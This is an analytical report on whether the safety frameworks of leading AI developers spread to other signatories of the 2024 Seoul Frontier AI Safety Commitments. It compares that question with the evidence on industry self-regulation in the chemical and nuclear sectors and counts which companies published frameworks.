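# Whether Frontier AI Safety Practices Spread from Leading Developers to the Rest of the Industry

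## What was supposed to spread, and between whom

Frontier AI safety practices are the procedures that developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models use to find out whether a model could help cause severe harm, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on critical systems, and to decide what to do if it could. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) each published a policy setting out such procedures between September 2023 and May 2024. Days after DeepMind published its policy, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including these three, had agreed to publish one. The three count as the leading developers here because they published first. Every other maker of large general-purpose models counts as second-tier, even companies as big as Microsoft and Meta.

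A safety practice does little if only a few firms follow it, because someone refused by one chatbot can turn to another with the same abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, warned in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that the policies could raise the total risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead. It proposed an escape clause. A developer that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had tried everything else, could in some scenarios continue if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic hoped instead for a "race to the top", in which competitors would adopt the same standard and then compete to solve the safety problems. The value of one firm's policy depends partly on what other firms do and partly on how good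 the policy is. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, judged in its scorecard *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that company frameworks, including those of the leading developers, had "weak teeth".

### Framework, evaluation, report

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds one. Its main component is the capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place.

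METR used biological weapons as its example. If tests show that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols, the developer needs two protections. It must keep users from getting that help, either by making the model refuse very reliably or by monitoring and restricting its use. Its security must also be strong enough that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run a copy without the restrictions. If the developer cannot stop the misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent the theft, it guards the weights as well as it can and builds no more models with that ability until its security is strong enough.

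A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached such a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, uses the term "frontier capability assessment" for much the same procedure, which determines whether a model could raise risks to public safety, for example by making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to develop. Typing a few questions into the finished product understates what a determined user could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore planned to run each test on a version without safeguards, tuned to perform as well as possible in the dangerous field, and again on the version with safeguards. The company uses the first score to decide how tightly to guard the model and the second to decide whether it may release it.

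A model report, also called a model card or system card, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. A framework makes promises about all future models, so outsiders who want to know whether a company kept them for a particular model have to start with that model's report.

### The first frameworks

The idea of a responsible scaling policy passed from a non-profit, ARC Evals (now METR), to a company, Anthropic, although Anthropic published first. Its Responsible Scaling Policy came out on 19 September 2023, and METR's proposal went online a week later. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help and credited it with originating the broader approach, which "inspired" the company's own. In its statement for the British AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic added that the Alignment Research Center, the parent body of ARC Evals, had first suggested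 such policies, and that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish one.

METR wanted a good policy to state what observations would show that it is unsafe to keep scaling up, what protections the developer needs, how it will catch early warning signs, whether it will pause if the protections are not ready, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word. METR expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Third parties would then compare and criticise the policies, and regulators could borrow from them. It did not think voluntary commitments would be enough. It also offered guidance on much simpler policies for developers who were not pushing the frontier, so a short framework from a second-tier company is not by itself a sign of bad faith.

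Anthropic's version graded whole models by "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Anthropic's models of the time at level 2, where a model may give some instructions for building a bioweapon but nothing useful beyond what a search engine would find. A level 3 model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic promised not to deploy such a model if expert testers trying to break its safeguards found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. It left level 4 undefined and promised to write the measures for it before any model reached level 3. Anthropic would have to pause training if its models became too capable for its safety measures, a commitment that its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called perhaps the most notable in the policy.

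OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which scored each model on a four-grade scale for each of four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. In cybersecurity, a model rated "high" could find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, and one rated "critical" could find and develop working exploits across all software projects, also without human help. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored "medium" or below with safeguards on, and would continue developing one only if it scored "high" or below. OpenAI admitted that the boundaries between grades were speculative. OpenAI (2025) gave the same two limits when it reported on its voluntary commitments ahead of the Paris AI summit.

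Google DeepMind was the last of the three to publish its framework, on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) defined "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. "Early warning evaluations" would alert the company before a model reached these levels. *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that DeepMind planned to repeat its tests at every sixfold increase in training compute or after three months of fine-tuning. DeepMind would respond to a warning with a mitigation plan that weighed overall benefits against risks, a looser commitment than Anthropic's. It aimed to have the framework running by early 2025, so one of the three examples for the rest of the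 industry was still largely a plan on the day of the Seoul announcement.

Despite these differences in format, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found the same basic elements in the three documents. Each company named the threats it was concerned about, committed to testing for them during training and before release, tied stronger security and safeguards to the results, and stated conditions under which it would halt.

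Anthropic also hoped every frontier developer would adopt such a policy. OpenAI urged others in the industry to take similar approaches and linked to METR's proposal. Dragan and colleagues hoped that sharing their approach would help the industry agree on standards. All three companies have since replaced the first versions of their texts. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's versions up to 3.4, and DeepMind issued a second version in February 2025.

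### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is slightly older than any of the frameworks. Its founders announced it jointly in July 2023 (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*) to advance safety research, identify best practices, and share knowledge with governments, academics and other companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, its members fund it through fees, their representatives sit on its board, and it does not lobby. At its launch, however, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...*, described it in Fortune as possibly the first true AI lobby.

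The Frontier Model Forum's membership has barely changed. Its *Publications* page dates the launch to 26 July 2023 and the arrival of Amazon and Meta to 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul announcement. In June 2025 its *Membership* page listed the same six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. As of September 2026, the Forum's news list showed no later arrivals. Three of the six are leading developers, if Google is counted in place of DeepMind, so Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are the only second-tier developers the Forum reaches directly. Any other developer has to learn from what the Forum publishes.

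Even for those three, membership is weak evidence that the Forum taught them anything. Applicants must already have publicly disclosed guidelines for evaluating and mitigating risks, and must show review processes that could delay or suspend a release. When Amazon and Meta joined, the Forum noted that both had been required to demonstrate a track record of building safeguards into development. Members would therefore have safety practices even if the Forum had no effect on them. Showing an effect would require evidence that a member changed after joining in a way that comparable outsiders did not.

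### The Seoul Commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the sixteen original signatories were headquartered in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China).

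The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20. Longterm Wiki, a third-party reference site, lists the chip designer Nvidia among the 20. The coding start-up Magic, which like Nvidia was not one of the original 16, appears in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of frameworks whose introduction refers to the Seoul pledge.

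Signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered items. Under them a signatory undertakes to:

- **I.** assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training, taking account of outside evaluations where suitable;
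- **II.** set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models come;
- **III.** explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risk within those thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights;
- **IV.** set out what it will do when a model meets or exceeds a threshold, and in the extreme case neither develop nor deploy the model if no safeguard can bring the risk down;
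- **V.** keep investing in its ability to do all this, and both contribute to and take account of emerging best practice;
- **VI.** hold itself to these promises, with assigned roles and enough resources;
- **VII.** be open with the public about how it carries them out, except where disclosure would raise risk or give away sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit, and share the withheld detail with trusted bodies such as its home government;
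- **VIII.** explain how outsiders take part, if they do at all, in judging its risks, its framework and its adherence to it.

The items cover the framework and, less firmly, the evaluations behind it. Support for the model report is weaker, because the promise to report publicly on a model's capabilities and limitations appears in a preliminary list of "current best practices", along with testing by outside experts and labels for AI-generated audio and video.

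Other clauses weaken Item IV, the strongest promise in the document. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced in existence, so a company a year behind the leaders could sign and then argue that none of its models qualified. A company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards or the setting of use, which leaves room for a threshold that no model will ever cross. Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why. The text provides for no inspections or penalties. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies that published frameworks after the summit.

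### Spread or mere likeness, conduct or mere paper

Twelve similar documents could result from diffusion or convergence. Diffusion is the spread of a practice because later adopters learned it from earlier ones, copied it or came under pressure from them. Convergence is practices becoming alike for any reason, including a common law or a common problem. Research on imitation and self-regulation gives reasons to expect either. Both lead to similar frameworks, so counting frameworks cannot distinguish them. The Seoul deadline makes this harder, because a signatory that published in early 2025 had promised two governments it would, and that promise alone could explain the document.

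The details that the Seoul text left open provide better evidence of spread. The text does not name cyberattacks or automated AI research as threats, and it does not prescribe numbered safety levels. If a second-tier developer's framework has these features, in wording close to a leading developer's, that is hard to explain without borrowing. The same is true of a framework that names its sources, as Anthropic named ARC Evals. Shared staff or advisers would also be evidence of borrowing. If practices converged without borrowing, companies with no contact would reach similar rules in their own words, or adoption would cluster around a legal deadline and stop where the law no longer applied. Testing for help with biological weapons is ambiguous evidence, because two companies that both do it could have read the same warnings from biologists.

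Whether a company copied a practice from another is a separate question from whether adopting it changed anything. Adoption is substantive if it changes what the company tests, discloses, delays or withholds, and nominal if the company produces the expected document or statement without changing its conduct to match. A company could copy nearly all of a rival's framework and never run a test, or develop serious safeguards on its own and publish little.

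Even before the Seoul pledge, there was a warning that developers might comply in name only. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

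A model that crosses its developer's own threshold would be the most informative case, because only then does the framework require something costly. Delaying or restricting the release, or adding expensive new security, would be strong evidence of substantive adoption, provided the company had no commercial reason to do so. Releasing the model on schedule with no new safeguards would be strong evidence against it. Most second-tier models may never cross their thresholds, and for them the practical test is whether each new release comes with results from the evaluations that the framework calls for. Missing results are only moderate evidence that the tests were not run, since item VII lets a company withhold some findings from the public.

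## What research on imitation and industry self-regulation predicts

Sociologists and economists were studying how practices spread through an industry, and how often companies adopt them only on paper, decades before anyone wrote a safety framework for AI. Their theories predict which parts of a framework other developers should copy first and which should lag. The best tests of these theories come from the American chemical industry, where researchers could compare companies' promises with the pollution their plants released.

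### Why organisations come to look alike

DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force making organisations similar. They described three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from governments, or from partners whose money or approval an organisation needs. Mimetic pressure arises when managers who are unsure what works copy an organisation that seems to know. Normative pressure comes from professionals who share a training and carry its standards between employers. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, organisations can become more alike in these ways without becoming more efficient.

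If AI developers adopt safety practices because of coercion, they should produce what a government or customer asked for at about the time it was due. Signatories of the Seoul Commitments should publish their frameworks close to the deadline and cover the items in the pledge but little else. They should be slower to adopt practices they pledged only "as appropriate", such as testing during training.

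Copying under uncertainty should follow a different pattern. Nobody knows exactly what score on a biology test makes a model dangerous, so a developer with a small safety staff has good reason to borrow a leading developer's list of threats and its thresholds. Definitions and headings should spread first, arbitrary details included, because text is the easiest thing to copy. For instance, a second-tier developer that adopted DeepMind's interval of retesting after each sixfold increase in compute, without explaining the number, would very probably have copied it. Skill at testing should spread later, because nobody can learn it from a published policy.

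In the professional route, practices spread through engineers who change jobs and outside testers, such as METR, who work with several companies. A company could therefore adopt the methods before it has a written safety policy. The methods should first reach the three second-tier members of the Frontier Model Forum and companies that hire from the leading developers. They should reach other companies late or never.

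These patterns can overlap. If a government demanded a framework because its officials had heard of the idea from METR, the result would be partly coercion and partly professional influence. The review chapter *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* notes that many researchers in this tradition treated similarity as a cause of diffusion, although DiMaggio and Powell had proposed it as a result. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objected that the approach is one-sided because it neglects cases where institutions grow apart. AI developers have at least one motive to diverge, since a company can attract users by refusing fewer requests than its rivals.

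### Structures detached from the work

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because the world around them regards such structures as proper. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive. Because the structure may do little for the work, or even get in its way, the organisation keeps the two apart, a practice sociologists call decoupling. A company might, for example, set up a safety committee whose conclusions never reach the people who set release dates.

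Decoupling can happen without deceit, because a manager may sincerely believe that the new policy has changed things. In AI, decoupling would show up as frameworks, committees and job titles that appear quickly, while delayed releases and spending on security appear late or not at all. The gap between policy and practice is probably widest where outsiders can see least. Anyone can check whether a released chatbot refuses a dangerous request, but hardly anyone outside a company can check how well it guards its model weights, so a developer that cares mainly about appearances would probably neglect weight security first.

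A gap between a company's safety framework and its practice may also close with time, because the staff hired to write the framework may press for the tests it promises. Evidence from a framework's first year therefore cannot show whether adoption is nominal or merely slow.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offered a good test because its main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), ran a large voluntary programme without penalties. It started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. This fits Jennifer Nash's finding that American trade associations impose environmental codes on their members in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe.

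Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to reduce waste continuously but let each company decide by how much, much as the Seoul Commitments let each signatory set its own thresholds. Each company graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke membership, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reported that it had never done so for failure to comply with the programme.

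American factories must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports for 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit. The difference between actual and expected emissions was the plant's score. They then averaged the scores for each company and tested whether members improved faster from one year to the next, using a model of roughly this form:

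improvement = (starting emissions, size, sector, focus on chemicals, visibility) + δ × membership + error

King and Lenox found a negative and statistically significant δ, meaning that members improved more slowly than otherwise similar non-members. When they gave each company its own baseline, the difference was no longer significant. But this second method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and membership rose only from 130 companies to 160. They were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not sped up improvement.

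The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but the acceleration came from companies outside the Responsible Care programme. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and regulators to these companies. If so, comparing members with non-members misses part of the programme's effect, because it changed both groups. An AI pledge could likewise put pressure on companies that never signed it, and a survey of signatories would miss that.

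The study covers only toxic releases, not accidents, emergency planning or the handling of products, which the codes also addressed. Its models explain only a small part of the variation in improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others did, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

King and Lenox attributed the result to opportunism. A company could join, look like every other member and use its membership as insurance, for instance by citing it after an accident as evidence that it had not been negligent. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, later discussed this in terms of adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, in which companies slacken once they have joined. He added free riding, since companies that never join still benefit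 from the industry's improved reputation.

Investors did respond to Responsible Care. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, followed the share prices of chemical companies in the five days after an accident at another company. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1%, and afterwards almost nothing. The improvement came from accidents at member companies, which now did less harm to the rest of the industry, and non-members benefited as much as members. Accidents explain only 1 to 2% of the movement in these prices, so the effects are small relative to the noise. Still, Barnett and King found that the time elapsed since Bhopal did not account for the change, as it might have if investors were simply forgetting the disaster.

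Regulators may have relaxed as well. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned safety inspections from the federal workplace regulator than non-members, and that their inspections were possibly more lenient. The difference was too small to lower their overall chance of an inspection. Still, if an AI pledge worked the same way, a government that scrutinized companies less because they had signed would be rewarding compliance in name only.

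### Who joins in the first place

The companies that joined Responsible Care already differed from those that stayed out. They were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals, and they emitted more than other companies in the same line of business. Selection effects are differences of this kind, which exist before a company joins and which a careless comparison would credit to the programme. In symbols:

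observed gap = effect of the programme on those who joined + gap that would have existed anyway

Differences between the companies that join a programme and those that don't can bias the comparison in either direction. Dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, so comparing only emissions would make the programme look worse than it was. Comparing only improvement could make it look better than it was, because a plant's emissions tend to return to normal after an exceptionally bad year anyway. King and Lenox adjusted for starting emissions partly for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum has entry requirements, so this bias probably makes it look more effective than it is.

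Estimates can vary a great deal with how researchers correct for companies choosing whether to join. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and concluded that Responsible Care reduced accidents. They first used regulators' pressure on a company over pollution as an instrumental variable, meaning something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect accidents. This gave an estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, the estimate dropped to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The larger estimate depends on pollution regulators having no direct effect on plant safety, which is open to doubt, and the smaller one on the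 researchers having measured every relevant difference between the matched companies.

Both estimates favour the programme, which weighs against King and Lenox's findings. Companies may work harder to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions because an explosion is expensive for the owner. By the same reasoning, AI developers should adopt most sincerely the practices that protect their own business, such as security against the theft of model weights, even though outsiders cannot see them. This contradicts the prediction from decoupling, so second-tier developers' treatment of security is a useful test of which prediction is right.

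Neither of these statistical methods will work on twenty signatories, which leaves before-and-after comparisons of single developers.

### Adding auditors

From 2005 the association required every member to obtain Responsible Care certification from an independent auditor. This answered the main criticism of the early programme and gave economists a clear date for before-and-after comparisons. King claimed some credit for the change in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he cited a federal government report on the influence of his research with Lenox.

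Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect of certification on average emissions across 821 plants, and the result held under several methods of correcting for selection. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant effect.

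A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems, so a company passed if it had procedures for setting and reviewing its goals, whatever its emissions. The American Chemistry Council still relies on such audits, and its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo them. The council also reports a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without figures for non-members nobody can tell how much of that the programme caused. An auditor who confirmed only that an AI developer had a framework and kept the right records would probably change as little. To change more, an audit would have to examine the developer's safety tests and the release decisions that followed.

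### The nuclear exception

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) credits INPO with surprising success in transforming safety at the country's plants. The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident anywhere would endanger them all.

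The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) reviews every American reactor about every two years, using teams that include experts from other power companies, and chief executives receive the findings in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Once a year the executives meet in a closed session and see all operators ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. James Ellis, a former INPO president, listed numerical grades, confidentiality and insurance rates among the reasons the system works. The commentator Jack Devanney thinks insurance matters most. American law in effect made the operators insurers of one another, and a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

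INPO can also turn to a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO has twice chosen to pass its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox drew on Rees to argue that Responsible Care lacked this threat of referral to a regulator. The arrangement has lasted, and INPO helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). When the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling, its co-chairman said that it would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

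The evidence for INPO is weaker in one respect than the evidence against Responsible Care. INPO reviews every American reactor, so there is no comparison group, and nobody can cleanly separate its effect from the NRC's. Some of the praise for INPO also comes from its own president. The case does show that competitors can agree to inspect and rank one another for decades.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

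The small number of frontier AI developers favours self-regulation. Small groups find it easier to cooperate because each member's conduct is visible and a few may care enough about the common good to provide it even if the rest contribute little. The Seoul Commitments have 20 signatories and INPO had 27 members in an NRC description, whereas King and Lenox's sample held about 1,500 chemical companies. AI developers may also share a reputation. If the public cannot tell one chatbot maker from another, a disaster at one could bring stricter rules for all, which would give the leading developers a selfish reason to help others improve.

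Competition is a reason to expect safety practices to spread less readily among AI developers. Regulation shielded the power companies from much of it, so a utility that spent an extra month on repairs did not lose its customers to a faster rival, whereas an AI developer that delays a model may. Competition law limits what the Frontier Model Forum could do about this, as it limited the chemical association, because rivals who punish one another for breaking a joint agreement risk violating it.

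The largest difference between the chemical and AI industries is in measurement. King and Lenox could catch the chemical companies only because the law forced every plant to report its releases in pounds, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent unit. A developer can report that its model fell below its own threshold on its own test, and a rival can report the same with an easier test and a higher threshold. AI companies can therefore gain a reputation for safety without doing much to earn it even more easily than chemical companies could, and outsiders would have more trouble noticing.

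When the first frameworks appeared, AI also had no regulator comparable to the NRC, although some governments have since passed laws. King and Lenox thought that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people with enough access to judge a company and no stake in the result. INPO used engineers from other power companies as reviewers, and their visits revealed little of competitive value. An AI developer that let in a rival's engineers would be showing them the research on which the two compete, so a similar scheme for AI would need equally skilled reviewers from outside the industry.

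## Which Seoul signatories published a safety framework

Whether a company published a safety framework is the easiest part of the Seoul Commitments to check. In December 2025 METR listed twelve signatories with frameworks. Six others had not published one: the Chinese developers 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the American start-up Inflection AI, France's Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. METR put IBM and Samsung in neither group. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance but had not published a framework for severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or appliance instead of in a data centre.

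| Signatory | Signed | Forum member | First framework | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Yes | September 2023 | Published, since revised |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Yes | December 2023 | Published, since revised |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes | May 2024 | Published, since revised |
| Magic | February 2025 | No | July 2024 | Published |
| Naver | May 2024 | No | 2024 | Published |
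| Meta | May 2024 | Yes | February 2025 | Published, since revised |
| G42 | May 2024 | No | February 2025 | Published |
| Cohere | May 2024 | No | February 2025 | Published |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | Yes | February 2025 | Published |
| Amazon | May 2024 | Yes | February 2025 | Published |
| xAI | May 2024 | No | February 2025 (draft) | Published, since revised |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | No | By March 2025 | Published |
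| Samsung | May 2024 | No | None for frontier models | On-device framework only; last evidence December 2025 |
| IBM | May 2024 | No | None | Summary of governance only; last evidence December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | No | None | No full framework; last evidence June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI | May 2024 | No | None | None known; last evidence June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | No | None | None known; last evidence December 2025 |
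| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | No | None | None known; last evidence December 2025 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | No | None | None known; last evidence December 2025 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | No | None | None known; last evidence December 2025 |

The evidence on the last eight companies varies in age. The Future of Life Institute gathered material up to 3 June 2026 on nine developers, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It found no published framework at Zhipu. It gave Mistral an F for its framework and told the company to publish a "full" one, so Mistral may have some partial text. The evidence on the other six is METR's list, which is a year old, so twelve is a minimum for December 2026.

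Inflection is a borderline case. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of promises companies made in 2023, cites an Inflection document titled "Our policy on frontier safety". METR still listed Inflection as a non-publisher in December 2025, presumably because it did not consider the document the kind of framework the Seoul Commitments called for.

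Other counts used different criteria. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treated all eight companies, including IBM and Samsung, as having broken their promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories on whether they had met every component of the pledge and judged that ten had not, including Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. METR's list records only that a document exists, and METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve.

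### The Paris deadline

The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), thirteen of the original sixteen had no framework when they signed in May 2024. Naver was the only one of the thirteen to publish in 2024, the year the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for its framework. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI followed in February 2025. The remaining six had not published by the end of the summit.

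Nvidia published its framework slightly late. It signed the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025 with Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025). An earlier copy of METR's list, which already included xAI's draft, still had Nvidia among the companies that had not published the frameworks they had promised. By 26 March Nvidia had published its framework, and METR (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so.

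Three signatories had published a safety framework by the day of the Seoul announcement, five by the end of 2024, eleven by mid-February 2025 and twelve by late March. The same twelve made up the full list in December 2025.

This is strong evidence that the deadline determined when most second-tier developers published. Amazon, xAI, Cohere and G42 have different products, owners and home governments, and it is hard to think of anything except the pledge that would have led them all to publish a document on catastrophic risk in the same month. The leading developers had less to do because they had already published. At the summit, OpenAI pointed to its existing framework and promised an update later in the year.

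It is less certain whether the deadline caused companies to publish at all. A company that already meant to publish in 2025 might have picked the week when governments and journalists were paying attention. Magic is the clearest example of a second-tier developer that needed no deadline, since it published its policy in July 2024, about seven months before it signed. But if many others had been moving towards publication on their own, some of the companies that missed the deadline should have published later in 2025, and none did. The Midas Project gave out six F grades nine days after the deadline, but that did not lead any of the remaining original signatories to publish either. The pledge probably caused several, perhaps most, of the frameworks published in February.

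Companies that did not sign provide further but weaker evidence. All twelve companies on METR's list of framework publishers signed the Seoul Commitments at some point, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, had no framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in 2026. The pledge may have led companies to publish, or the companies willing to write a framework may also have been the ones willing to sign. Two Chinese companies are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since the three Chinese signatories did not publish frameworks either.

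The bunching of publication dates does not show where the companies got their text. A company with a deadline a few weeks away has a strong reason to copy, so government pressure could have led it to publish a framework whose content came from Anthropic.

### Forum members and the rest

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework. Of the fourteen other signatories, six did, or 43%. If the twelve publishers had been scattered at random among the twenty signatories, the chance that all six Forum members would be among them is

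C(12,6) / C(20,6) = 924 / 38,760 ≈ 0.024

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k companies out of n. A gap this large would arise by luck about once in forty times, so members really were more likely to publish. That does not mean that the Forum made them do it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invented the format, and Anthropic credited METR, not the Forum, with the idea. Leaving these three out gives a fairer comparison, between the three second-tier members (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) and the same fourteen outsiders. All three published, but now the chance of that happening at random is

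C(9,3) / C(17,3) = 84 / 680 ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are also American, and American signatories published more often than others whether or not they belonged to the Forum. Among the five other American signatories outside the leading three, Magic, Nvidia and xAI published while IBM and Inflection did not. Comparing only these eight American companies raises the chance to 20 in 56, or about 0.36, which is no evidence of a Forum effect at all. With so few companies, though, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

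Size is another difference. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among the largest companies in the world. They have lawyers and policy staff who can write a framework at short notice, and they would attract more attention than a start-up if they broke a promise to two governments. Size does not explain everything, since IBM and Samsung are also very large, but neither competes with the leading developers at the top of the market as Meta does.

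Microsoft's timing is the best evidence on how Forum membership affects publication. Microsoft helped found the Forum in July 2023 and published its framework in February 2025, the same month as three non-members. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 and also published in February 2025. If membership alone had been enough, at least one of these three members should have published well before the deadline. The Forum may still have helped them write better frameworks.

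Home country doesn't fully explain which signatories published either. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both in Abu Dhabi, but only G42 published a framework. In South Korea, Naver published one for its frontier models and Samsung did not. Differences between individual companies must explain much of the variation.

### Reasons for not publishing

A company that has not published a safety framework can argue that it has no frontier model. Under a strict reading of the definition in the text that AGORA reproduces, perhaps only a handful of companies would have anything to assess at any time.

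The argument has some force for Samsung, whose on-device models have to be small. It also fits Inflection, because Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed. It is weak for most of the others. The signatories undertook to publish a framework by a fixed date, and the sentence setting that date did not make it conditional on having a frontier model. A framework is a plan for what to do when a model becomes dangerous, and a company can write one before it has such a model, as Anthropic did when it set rules for a level of ability that none of its models had reached.

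METR also made it easy for companies without a frontier model to publish a framework, by posting an example called *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* on its website. Such a signatory could have kept its promise in two pages by stating that it had no frontier model, specifying how it would know when that changed, and committing to fuller testing from then on. Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere all published frameworks, though they were no closer to the frontier than some of the signatories that did not.

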